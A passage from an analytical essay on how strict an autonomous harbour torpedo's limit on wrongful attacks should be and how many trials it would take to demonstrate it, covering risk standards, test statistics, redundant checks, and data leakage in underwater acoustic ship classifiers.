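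The current version doesn't require such numbers, though NDIA explains that programmes may use quantitative data where valid data exist. For software, *MIL-STD-882E* says that the probability of failure is difficult to determine and can't be based on historical data. It instead grades software by how much control the software has over a hazard, and calls for the most thorough analysis and testing where software can cause a catastrophe and nobody can intervene. These grades guide how thoroughly engineers look for faults but don't set an acceptable number of wrongful attacks.

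The U.S. Air Force's *Airworthiness Risk Assessment and Acceptance* uses a similar matrix of severity and probability for military aircraft. For large civil aeroplanes, American and European guidance sets a target probability of about one in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition. Regulators derived this target from a historical rate of roughly one serious accident per million flight hours. They attributed about a tenth of these accidents to aircraft systems and divided the result among an assumed 100 possible failure conditions.

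One wrongful attack every 20 years is one per 175,000 hours on watch. The aviation target is about 57 times stricter, even when all 100 failure conditions are added together. The comparison is arguably too lenient on the weapon, because airline passengers choose to fly and benefit from taking the risk, while the crew of a passing freighter gets no benefit.

States have also agreed to treaty limits on how often some weapons may fail. Under the 1996 rules on mines in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, no more than 10% of remotely delivered anti-personnel mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than 1 in 1,000 may still work as mines after 120 days. These limits concern a timer and a battery, which are much easier to test than a weapon's choice of target.

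American policy on autonomous weapons contains no comparable number. The Department of Defense directive calls for "sufficient confidence" and makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but it gives no thresholds. Its glossary defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as avoiding all risk by never engaging targets. The directive also requires testing to a standard that fits the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. This is the right principle, but programme offices and reviewers still have to turn it into a figure. It is unclear whether any other state has published one.

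Even if the United States published a numerical limit on unintended engagements, that limit might not cover wrongful attacks as defined here. An unintended engagement is, broadly, the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The 40 submarines that the two-label weapon attacked might not count towards the limit, because the weapon's specification made them targets.

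### Which standard to apply

An absolute limit, the same for every weapon in peacetime waters, has the great advantage that a weapon can clearly fail it. It also protects foreign crews however much the coastal state wants the weapon. The usual objection is that it ignores the benefits. A weapon guarding a port that is attacked every month would face the same limit as one guarding a port that has never been attacked, although the first might stop 240 attacks in 20 years and the second none. But the coastal state gets the benefits while passing ships bear the risk, which seems a good reason to let the decision rule tighten the limit but never loosen it.

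Others would require the weapon to be at least as good as trained humans. It would be odd to reject a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than the crew it replaces, but how hard this standard is to meet depends on which humans are used for comparison. A sonar operator who has only the weapon's sonar data may do no better than the weapon, whereas an officer on a patrol boat can hail the ship, look at it and wait. If the weapon replaces the patrol boat, it should be compared with the boat's crew. Nobody is likely to know a crew's error rate to within one in a million either. Human errors also vary from one crew to the next, while every copy of a weapon may share the same fault.

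The human standard came up in a public dispute in February 2026 between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, whose model Claude the military was already using for tasks such as intelligence analysis. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power them (Amodei, 2026). He argued that without proper oversight, such weapons couldn't be relied on to exercise the judgement that professional troops show every day. He added that the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work with it on improving reliability.

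The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models "for any lawful purpose". According to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026), under secretary Emil Michael responded by accusing Amodei of lying and of wanting personal control of the US military. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

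Michael held the research and engineering post, which is responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds, so he was well placed to answer with a number. The remarks Fortune quotes are about who controls the military. In his statement, Amodei doesn't give an error rate or say what rate would be good enough. He was also referring to the general-purpose models of early 2026, which newer ones have since overtaken. The harbour weapon would more likely use a small model trained on sonar. Someone would have to measure the error rate of either kind on the actual task.

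Many officials would set the limit according to military need. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the American requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" as a calculation of risk that depends on the weapon's function, the time available, the environment and the ways it might fail. In 2016 American diplomats defended the phrase's vagueness by arguing that the right level varies with the setting. Military need has since become more prominent. According to revised targeting doctrine quoted in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a republished Bloomberg report, the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

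In a September 2026 memo on drone defences, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system, as ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports. That is sensible, since C_m belongs in the decision rule. But the memo also requires an official who rejects a request to sign an explanation, which makes approval the easier choice.

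However, the need to stop attacks can't justify relying on a weak classifier in quiet waters. If the navy considers a missed attack just as bad as a wrongful one, the required probability falls from 99% to 50%, but the evidence must still favour "attack" by about 100,000 to one. The alarms described above favour it by 990 to one. The navy would have to claim that a missed attack is about 100 times worse than sinking an innocent ship to justify acting on them.

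The other difficulty is that the people who estimate the need for a weapon usually want it. In 2008, for example, the Pentagon decided that after 2018 it would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded. In 2017, with replacements not ready, it dropped the deadline. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) raised a similar concern about the update of Directive 3000.09, asking how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revision sped up fielding or compressed testing. The White House has ordered a yearly review of the directive, which could either tighten or loosen a threshold.

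The people who write a weapon's requirements also have to include the threshold, because a limit missing from the requirements is unlikely to be tested. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, of ten officials on ten military AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The sample is tiny, some projects were at an early stage and not all of them were weapons.

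A different objection is that no error rate can justify handing the decision to kill to a machine. On this view, a person who is attacked is owed a decision by someone who can understand what killing means and answer for it, which even a weapon that made one mistake in a billion would not provide. American policy does not take this view, since it does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service notes. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) comes closer. It proposes a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, whatever their accuracy, and would restrict the rest to "military objectives by nature".

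The proposal would restrict even an accurate harbour weapon. In wartime a foreign warship is a military objective by nature, but a trawler fitted with torpedo tubes is one only because of how it is used. The weapon therefore could not attack the trawler, even after detecting the sound of it firing.

The objection to delegation doesn't depend on how often weapons err, so better test results can't refute it. The disagreement is over whether a mistaken killing is bad only because of its result. Someone who thinks it is should prefer whichever system kills fewer innocent people, and would have to accept the weapon if it did better than the patrol boat. Someone who disagrees can accept more mistakes to keep a person responsible, but should say how many more. They also have to explain how the weapon differs from an old-fashioned mine, which kills without anyone deciding to attack that particular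 ship, or say that mines are wrong too. Anyone who would still allow autonomous attacks on objects needs a threshold for mistaken ones, because an attack on a ship can kill its crew.

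## How many trials it takes to show it

A threshold is useful only if somebody can show that the weapon meets it. In the harbour approach, the limit is one wrongful attack per million passages, because the government will tolerate one such attack in 20 years. The simplest test is to take out the torpedo, let harmless ships pass and count how often the weapon would have fired. Each passage is a trial, which is clean if the weapon would not have fired.

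### The zero-failure formula

Let *p* be the error rate the navy wants to rule out. If the weapon's true rate were *p*, the chance of one clean trial would be 1 − *p*, and the chance of *n* clean trials in a row would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At confidence level *C*, the navy can claim a rate below *p* only if a weapon that bad would produce such a run at most 1 − *C* of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 1 − *C* and taking logarithms gives

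*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*),

rounded up to a whole trial. At 95%, *n* is close to 3 / *p* when *p* is small.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean trials needed at 95% | Time at 50,000 ships a year | Trials needed if one failure is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 2 days | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3 weeks | About 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 7 months | About 47,400 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 6 years | About 474,000 |
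| 1 in 1 million | About 3.0 million | 60 years | About 4.7 million |

Browne and Bailey expect that a military AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties to build statistical confidence. Thousands of trials without an error could rule out an error rate of 1 in 1,000, but the harbour limit is a thousand times stricter.

Only trials with harmless ships count towards these totals. The threshold for detecting attackers is much looser, so showing that the weapon meets it takes far fewer trials. If the weapon detects 11 simulated attackers out of 11, the navy can claim with 95% confidence that it detects more than 75% of such attackers. Dividing the trials equally between attackers and harmless ships would waste most of the attacker trials.

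The 95% confidence level is a convention. Raising it to 99% takes about 54% more trials. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the same formula for driverless cars and notes that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% for components. At 50% confidence, 693 error-free trials would be enough to claim an error rate below 1 in 1,000. A weapon's requirements should therefore fix the confidence level as well as the error rate. Otherwise, a programme that is running late can meet its threshold by lowering the confidence level.

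### Allowing for a failure

A zero-failure test often rejects good weapons. A weapon that errs once in 10,000 trials has a tenth of the error rate allowed by a 1-in-1,000 requirement, but it has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 2,995 trials and failing the test. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the car-safety standard ISO 21448 has a zero-failure rule for distance driven, so a single hazardous event before the end fails the test.

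The navy could allow one error instead. The chance of at most one error in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. For an error rate of 1 in 1,000, this falls to 5% at about 4,740 trials. The good weapon's chance of rejection drops from 26% to about 8%.

The navy must choose its plan before the first trial. If it begins with the zero-failure plan, sees one error and then extends the test to 4,740 trials, a weapon with a true error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass about 7.6% of the time, although the navy would still report 95% confidence.

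A sequential test makes such extensions legitimate by writing them into the rule. The best-known version, which the statistician Abraham Wald devised during the Second World War, can be used to decide whether a weapon is good or bad. Suppose a good weapon errs once in 10,000 trials and a bad one once in 1,000. After each trial, testers divide the probability of the results so far if the weapon is good by their probability if it is bad. A trial without an error multiplies this ratio by 0.9999 / 0.999, which barely changes it, while an error divides it by ten. The testers accept the weapon if the ratio reaches 18 and reject it if the ratio falls to about 0.105. These limits keep the chance of accepting a bad weapon near 5% and the chance of rejecting a good one near 10%.

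Under this rule, a weapon with no errors passes after 3,210 trials, and each error adds about 2,560 more. A weapon is rejected if it makes an error in the first 57 trials or a second error within about the first 2,600.

Sequential tests save most of their time on bad weapons, and they cannot shorten the 60 years. A rule that accepts any weapon after *m* clean trials will also accept a weapon exactly at the limit if its first *m* trials happen to be clean. To keep the chance of this at 5%, *m* must still be about 3.0 million.

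### Where the assumptions break

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that they represent the traffic the weapon will meet, and that the navy fields the version it tested. Any of these assumptions can be false even if the weapon makes no errors in the test.

Suppose the 2,995 clean trials came from 30 ferries, each crossing about 100 times. If the weapon's output depends only on the ship, the navy has in effect run 30 trials. Thirty clean trials rule out only error rates above about 9.5%. Passages on the same calm night are also not independent, because the same water carries all their sounds.

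More trials of the same kind may not help. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied software that decides when a driverless car should intervene. They calculated the lowest probability, given an assessor's stated beliefs, that the software met its target. In their example, assuming the trials were independent gave the most optimistic answer. When the assessor had any doubt about independence, the guaranteed probability rose with the first clean trials but eventually fell towards zero, because a very long clean run might come from one long stretch of easy conditions, which is little evidence about hard ones. This is a worst-case result, but it is a good reason to spread trials over many ships, seasons and sea states. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian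 Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) give a way to calculate bounds when outcomes may be correlated.

Trials also have to match the mix of traffic the system will meet. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. With Germany's ratio of dogs to cats, the figure is 90.7%. Testers can reweight results to match real traffic, but they must then recalculate the statistical strength, because reweighting changes it.

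Even a representative sample contains few unusual ships. This harbour has only 100 dredger passages a year, so about six would appear among 2,995 trials. If dredgers have their own limit of 1 in 1,000, the navy needs 2,995 clean dredger passages, which would take 30 years to collect. Wiesbrock likewise argues that when a system detects people on railway tracks, testers must prove its failure rate separately for each skin colour.

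The last assumption fails when somebody changes the software. Salako and Muhammad limit their results to the period between significant updates or changes in the environment, unless the assessor uses a model that accounts for the change. Repairs also count as changes, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make software. Engineers can regain confidence only by running the repaired version for a long time without seeing a failure that the fix introduced. For a recognition model, a fix usually means retraining, which may change its answers for ships unrelated to the original error.

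### What a prior may contribute

A 95% confidence level is not a 95% probability that the weapon meets its limit. Bayesian methods do give such a probability, but they need a prior, which states how likely each error rate was judged to be before the trials. The trial results then shift probability towards the error rates that best fit them.

With a uniform prior, which treats every error rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the required number of clean trials is almost the same as before. A more favourable prior is equivalent to having already run some clean trials. Suppose the navy can run 30,000 real trials and wants a 95% probability that the rate is below one in a million. In the simplest model, its prior must be equivalent to about 2.97 million clean trials. But a prior that strong already implies a 94.8% probability that the weapon meets the limit, so seven months of flawless testing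 would raise that probability by only 0.2 percentage points.

The prior therefore needs evidence of its own. Trials of an earlier version may count, with less weight to reflect what has changed. A mathematical proof that the release circuit cannot fire without two signals may also count, although it doesn't show whether the signals are right. A developer's good record counts for much less than people tend to think. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all *n* of its past projects and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2), which is 90% after eight successes.

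*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) finds that prior knowledge helps substantially if a vehicle's design justifies strong expectations of safety before road testing. That condition is hard to meet for a recognition model because engineers can't infer its reliability from its design.

An assessor rarely has grounds for a complete prior, and its details can greatly change the number of trials needed. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a few beliefs, such as how likely the error rate is to be below 1 in 10,000, and then finds the least favourable prior that fits them. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, compare this method with the uniform prior. To support a 99% chance that the next 46 uses will all succeed, the uniform prior requires 4,602 clean trials. Keeping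 only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of error rates, and assuming the worst within each range, raises the number to between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on the ranges.

One failure raises the number of trials required from 4,602 to 9,229 with the uniform prior, and from 46,861 to 52,320 with one of the conservative priors. For some sets of beliefs, no number of clean trials can make up for a single failure, because the assessor never had evidence to exclude a very unreliable weapon.

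A navy that fixes the fault and restarts the count from zero after every failure will eventually get a run of trials without a failure by luck. The same paper cites an earlier finding by Bev Littlewood and David Wright that it is more cautious to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the count and assume that the fix changed nothing.

The type of failure also matters. In the car example from 2026, some assessors recorded only that the software had erred, while others recorded whether it had raised a false alarm or missed a danger. Given the same beliefs and about 900 billion error-free trials, assessors who knew the type of error needed roughly 10 trillion more trials after one error, about a thousand times as many as those who didn't, so leaving out the type made the claim look stronger. For the harbour weapon, recording errors only as "misclassified" could have the same effect,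 because it counts wrongful attacks and missed attacks together.

### The impossibility arguments

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would fail about once every 10 billion hours, so testing one copy until its first failure would take over a million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

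They also considered whether debugging could reach the required reliability faster. Using data from six programs, they fitted a trend to the fall in the failure rate as engineers removed bugs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last bug that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so each later fix takes longer to find and improves the software less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

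Littlewood and Strigini also put the argument in Bayesian terms. If software has run without failure for some period and the assessor knows nothing else, the chance that it will run without failure for the same period again is only 50%. More generally, after *t*₀ clean trials the chance of another *t* is *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*). After 30,000 clean passages, the harbour weapon would have about a 3% chance of making no wrongful attack in the next million passages, or 20 years of traffic.

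Kalra and Paddock applied the argument to driverless cars. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier would take 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take the same fleet about 400 years and 8.8 billion miles, because it requires observing around 96 deaths.

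In a mailing-list debate, Jones (2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*) calls the 400-year figure "just silly" because 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but it would put 100,000 cars on public roads before anyone had shown that they were safe. In the same exchange, Lorenzo Strigini defends the original conclusion, though he considers it more realistic to ask how much the driving can add to earlier evidence.

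A larger fleet suits the harbour weapon better, because a weapon without a torpedo can't hurt anyone. Sixty such weapons in sixty similar harbours would record three million passages in a year. The harbour limit of one wrongful attack in 175,000 hours is also less extreme than the limits that prompted the impossibility arguments. Butler and Finelli reserve "ultrareliability" for less than one failure in 10 million hours, and would call the harbour limit moderate reliability.

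They also make an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. The harbour weapon meets a new ship about every ten minutes. If its recognition model can process a recording in a tenth of a second, it could work through three million recordings in three and a half days. Obtaining three million different recordings that represent the traffic is harder, and whether simulated ones will do is a separate problem. Looking back on their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) similarly wrote that cheap computing had made enormous simulated tests possible, so more of the doubt now concerned whether the test equipment and its answer key were trustworthy.

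They also complained that readers thought they had set a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. They had not, and thought it absurd to apply the same limit to every system. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), written at Britain's defence laboratory, takes the middle position that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all.

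Researchers working on driverless cars have recently tried to make each trial more informative. Testers can concentrate on dangerous scenarios instead of collecting ordinary miles, but *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) finds that neither approach is always better. *CUBICS* (2026) keeps a separate failure probability for each kind of situation and updates it as evidence arrives. For the harbour weapon, this could show that the evidence is strong for freighters in calm water and almost absent for dredgers in a storm. That would help the navy decide where the weapon may operate, but it would not reduce the number of trials needed for any one situation.

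### Two checks and what they share

Engineers often try to avoid the long test by adding a second check. Suppose the weapon may fire only if a sonar model and a separate tracking system both classify the contact as an attacker. Each misclassifies 1 harmless ship in 1,000, a rate the navy can show with about 3,000 error-free trials of each system if the true rates are somewhat lower. If the two err independently, both are wrong for 1 harmless ship in 1,000 × 1,000, or one in a million, so six weeks of testing seem to replace 60 years.

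Now suppose that 5% of each check's failures are shared, perhaps because a damaged propeller makes both fail. Shared failures then occur in 5 of every 100,000 passages (0.05 × 0.001). Coincidences among the other failures add less than one in a million. With 50,000 passages a year, there would be about 2.5 wrongful attacks a year, some 50 times the limit. That is far fewer than the 50 a year expected with one check, but adding a third would help little if the same propeller damage made it fail too.

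Separate teams and different software do not guarantee independent failures. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on average 7 times in 10,000, and they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini give one reason, that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of ships are hard to classify, and each of two checks gets a tenth of those ships wrong but none of the others. Each check then has an overall error rate of 1 in 1,000. Even if the two checks err independently on the hard ships, both are wrong on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all ships, or 1 in 10,000. This is a hundred times the 1 in 1,000,000 found by multiplying their overall error rates.

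Testing directly for shared failures brings back the original problem, because it takes three million trials to show that both checks fail together less than once in a million passages. A shorter test could lead the navy to conclude wrongly that the checks are independent. If 5% of failures were shared, the navy would expect about 1.5 joint failures in 30,000 trials, but it would see none about 22% of the time.

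A better design pairs a complex check with one simple enough that it may have no faults. Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby showed that an assessor can then multiply the complex check's failure rate by the probability that the simple one is imperfect. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes this calculation as pure arithmetic. For example, a few lines of code could lock the torpedo unless the base had sent a coded message that an attack was under way. If the sonar model errs once in 1,000 and engineers put the chance of any fault in the lock at 1%, the combined failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000 while the lock should be closed. The engineers still need good evidence for the 1%, and the lock offers no protection once the base has sent the message.

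### If no test can be enough

The navy probably should not field the weapon as first described, which watches the approach all year with full authority to attack, because no affordable test will show that it meets the limit. But the navy can change what the weapon is allowed to do until the evidence is sufficient.

One way is to limit the conditions in which the weapon may attack. Suppose 29,956 trials without a wrongful attack have shown that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 harmless passages. The government tolerates one wrongful attack in 20 years, or 0.05 a year. The navy can therefore arm the weapon for 0.05 / 0.0001 = 500 harmless passages a year, less than four days of normal traffic. It could arm the weapon only during an alert, after closing the shipping lane and warning ships to stay away. If the trials had shown only that the rate was below 1 in 1,000, the limit would be 50 passages,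 or about nine hours.

The drawback, which the yearly total doesn't show, is that each of those 500 ships faces a risk of up to 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the original limit per passage. Traffic during an alert may also look unusual, with warships leaving in a hurry and freighters turning back, so trials from ordinary weeks won't represent it.

The other way is to withhold the weapon's authority to attack. The harbour weapon can have a cable to the shore, so it could report suspected attackers and leave the decision to an officer. A false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would then mean about one call a week for the patrol boat. Every passage would also serve as another trial. Salako and Muhammad note that when a safety system intervenes, testers must reconstruct what would otherwise have happened. A torpedo would destroy much of the evidence about whether the ship was harmless. If the weapon only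 reports, the ship sails on and testers can find out what it was doing.

They also describe "confidence bootstrapping", in which a developer deploys a system in stages and uses safe operation at each stage to support moving to the next. The navy could do the same by granting authority for a few hours, then a few days, as clean passages accumulate. Any significant software update would weaken the evidence, and the navy might then return the weapon to reporting only.

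Neither remedy works well for a weapon moored in deep water without a reliable link. If it can't attack by itself, it is little more than a sensor, and if it is allowed to operate only a few days a year, somebody has to reach it to switch it on and off. Its government could leave it ashore or accept a higher limit. Littlewood and Strigini regard a looser requirement as a social and political decision about acceptable risk. A government that accepted the higher limit would have to defend it openly, including to the states whose ships pass the weapon.

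## Testing target recognition on recorded and simulated data

A navy can replay recordings of ships to test a weapon's identification software, since it cannot wait for three million ships to pass the weapon. It can reuse the same recordings to test every new version without hiring vessels. How useful the results are depends mainly on where the recordings came from and who chose them.

### From sound to decision

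A hydrophone is an underwater microphone that turns changes in water pressure into a voltage, which a converter samples thousands of times a second. Several hydrophones together can also show the direction a sound comes from, because it reaches them at slightly different times. If two of them are 1.5 metres apart and a ship lies on the line through both, its sound reaches the farther one a thousandth of a second later.

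Software then turns the samples into a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. *UniqueShip* (Hashemi, Stout and colleagues, 2026) used five-second clips with 20,000 samples a second. One of its methods takes 512 samples at a time, about a fortieth of a second of sound, and measures the energy in bands 39 Hz wide. It then moves forward 256 samples and repeats, producing a grid of about 257 frequencies by 390 moments.

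Shorter slices of a recording show more precisely when a sound occurred, but make nearby frequencies harder to separate. A four-bladed propeller turning twice a second beats the water at 8 Hz, which frequency bands 39 Hz wide cannot separate from other low sounds. Sonar analysts rely on such steady tones, which can reveal how fast a ship's shaft is turning. *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise* (Tyagi, 2026) therefore used filters up to a second long, which can separate tones about 1 Hz apart. A torpedo launch is a brief event, so the harbour weapon would need short slices as well.

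A classifier, usually a neural network, takes the spectrogram and gives each class a confidence score. The software then combines the scores and bearings from successive clips into a track of one vessel. Soti, Sone and colleagues (2026) tested a simple classifier in *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification*. Its macro F1 rose from 0.62 on single clips to 0.70 when they combined all the clips from a recording. For each class, F1 combines the share of vessels in that class that the model finds with the share of the model's answers for that class that are right. Macro F1 is the average over classes, and a perfect model scores 1.

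In the last step, a rule compares the track with the four-label specification and determines whether the weapon attacks the contact, reports it or leaves it alone.

Most published research tests whether software can tell types of vessel apart. If the harbour weapon confused a tanker with a cargo ship, it would cause no harm, since both are just passing through. But navies rarely publish recordings of torpedo launches, so these tests provide the best public evidence of how such software performs on unfamiliar sounds.

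### Why published scores are too high

ShipsEar, one of the most widely used public datasets, holds about three hours of sound from 90 recording sessions near a Spanish port. Soti and colleagues reached 99.1% accuracy on its five classes with a small network, but they distrusted the result. Their copy came as five-second clips, already divided into training and test sets, without enough information to trace each clip to its session. The test set may therefore contain the next five seconds of a passage in the training set. They had also used the test clips to choose settings. They cite another team that did not split any session between the training and test sets, and got 64% with a standard network and 70% with an improved method. The networks differed, so the division of the data may not explain the whole drop.

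DeepShip is larger, with 47 hours of sound from 265 ships of four types. Soti and colleagues reached a best macro F1 of 0.72 on the test set when they did not split any recording between the training and test sets. When they tried to reproduce a published accuracy of 95%, their network classified 99% of its training clips correctly but only 62% of the clips they had held back. The original publication gave too little detail to explain the gap.

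The general problem is data leakage, in which information about the test set gets into the training set. Hashemi and colleagues measured its effect by testing the same type of network twice on each of three datasets. In one test they divided the audio at random, so the same ships appeared in both the training and test sets. In the other they kept all of each ship's recordings in the same set.

| Dataset | Vessel and background classes | Accuracy with leakage | Accuracy with ships kept apart |
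|---|---|---|---|
| VTUAD | 5 | 88.8% | 41.6% |
| DeepShip | 4 | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| UniqueShip | 5 | 82.6% | 66.5% |

VTUAD is affected most, probably because it consists of one-second clips from only 93 ships. A network can do well on it by memorising individual ships, which doesn't help with new ships.

Hashemi and colleagues built UniqueShip to prevent this. It contains 2,460 hours of noise from 4,218 ships. They found that doubling the number of ships in the training data raised accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, while doubling the hours of sound raised it by only about 1 point. A navy that can fund more recording should therefore record new ships before recording the same ones again.

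Testing only on ships absent from the training data may seem too strict for a harbour, where the same ferries pass every day. The 2025 paper *The Computation of Generalized Embeddings for Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition* instead divides DeepShip by date, with older recordings for training and newer ones for testing, as would happen in real use. Almost 60% of the test samples then come from ships absent from the training data. Testers of the harbour weapon could divide their recordings the same way and report results separately for ships that are in the training data and ships that are not.

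The navy also cannot assume that the weapon will recognise ships that visit regularly. Tyagi tested whether software could match a ship to an earlier passage of the same ship, using 40 ships. The software's first choice was right for about 25% of queries, which is far better than chance but far too low for deciding whom to attack. An earlier version of the test scored 16 to 21 points higher because the archive held some passages more than once under different catalogue numbers. Tyagi compared the audio itself and found repeats that could not be identified from the catalogue entries.

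### A different place or season

Factors other than new ships also cause problems. *When Big Data Becomes a Curse* (Spadon, Renaud and Aravindan, 2026) studied 908,072 recordings from 20 listening stations off Atlantic Canada and trained software to judge whether ships had reported their position within 50 km during a recording. It measured performance by AUC, the chance that the software scores a random recording with a ship higher than a random one without, so guessing gives 0.5.

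The AUC was 0.661 when recordings were divided at random, 0.612 at stations absent from the training data, and 0.603 when the software was trained in one season and run in another. At new stations, the software lost about 30% of its advantage over guessing. This drop is a more useful finding than the low scores themselves. The scores are a poor guide to what a better model could do, because this one used only five simple features and a hydrophone may not pick up a ship 50 km away.

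The share of recordings with a ship nearby ranged from 0.5% at one deployment to 99.8% at another. At one station it fell from 4.5% to 0.5% between seasons. A score high enough to justify an alarm in one place or month may therefore be far too low in another.

The same five features could also reveal which of two hydrophone models had made a recording, with a balanced accuracy of 74% to 86%, compared with 50% for guessing. Spadon and colleagues point out that the software may have detected the season instead, because nearly all the stations changed hydrophones between seasons. Either explanation would be a problem for a weapon. Suppose every recording of a torpedo launch comes from a naval test range and every recording of a freighter from the harbour. A classifier could score 100% by recognising the range's hydrophones. If the navy later fitted that model of hydrophone to the harbour weapon,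 the classifier might label every freighter an attacker. Testers can catch this by recording harmless ships on the range and staging launches in the harbour.

### A sealed test set

The best protection against these mistakes is a set of recordings that the developer has never seen. A separate team should collect it with the weapon's own type of hydrophone, at the weapon's planned depth, over at least a full year. The team has to identify each vessel by some means other than its sound. Public datasets rely on the radio signals in which ships report their identity and position, but a submerged submarine sends none and a trawler may have switched its transmitter off, so the team would also need radar, cameras and a patrol boat.

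The recordings must also include several ships close together. UniqueShip leaves out any sound recorded with two or more vessels within 2 km, which makes the labels cleaner but the task easier. In the harbour approach, a ship enters about every ten and a half minutes and, at 12 knots, takes about 11 minutes to cross a circle 4 km wide. If ships arrive at random, a ship inside that circle shares it with at least one other about 64% of the time. Tests with one ship at a time would therefore leave out the conditions in which the weapon would usually operate.

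Once the set is ready, the developer hands over a frozen version of the software, and the team runs it once and reports all the results. Repeated attempts would inflate the score even if nobody cheated. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions on the same 1,000 recordings, and each version is really 90% accurate. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 92% by luck. Once the developer learns which recordings the software got wrong, those recordings become development data, so the team should collect enough for several sealed sets.

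### The mine-hunter that met familiar mines

A Pentagon test of Knifefish, an uncrewed underwater vehicle that searches for naval mines, shows what a navy fails to learn without such a set. Knifefish carries no weapon. After a crew recovers it, machine-learning software on the ship analyses its sonar data. In May 2019 Navy operators ran 12 missions near the entrance to Boston harbour, six in each of two areas with imitation mines moored in the water, lying on the seabed or buried in it.

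The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) judged the testing of the Knifefish underwater vehicle adequate for its limited objectives. But *Knifefish UUV*, a chapter of the office's annual report for 2019, says the test areas resembled those where developers had trained and tuned the classification software, so the office couldn't assess how well the system would work in unfamiliar waters. The tests also included only a few types of mine, all of which the developers had used.

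The test also produced no data on whether Knifefish could tell mines from harmless objects that look like them. A detector that classified every rock as a mine would find all the mines, so a detection rate means little without a false alarm rate. For a mine-hunter, false alarms mostly waste divers' time. The equivalent test of the harbour weapon would use only simulated attackers, so it would give no evidence about wrongful attacks.

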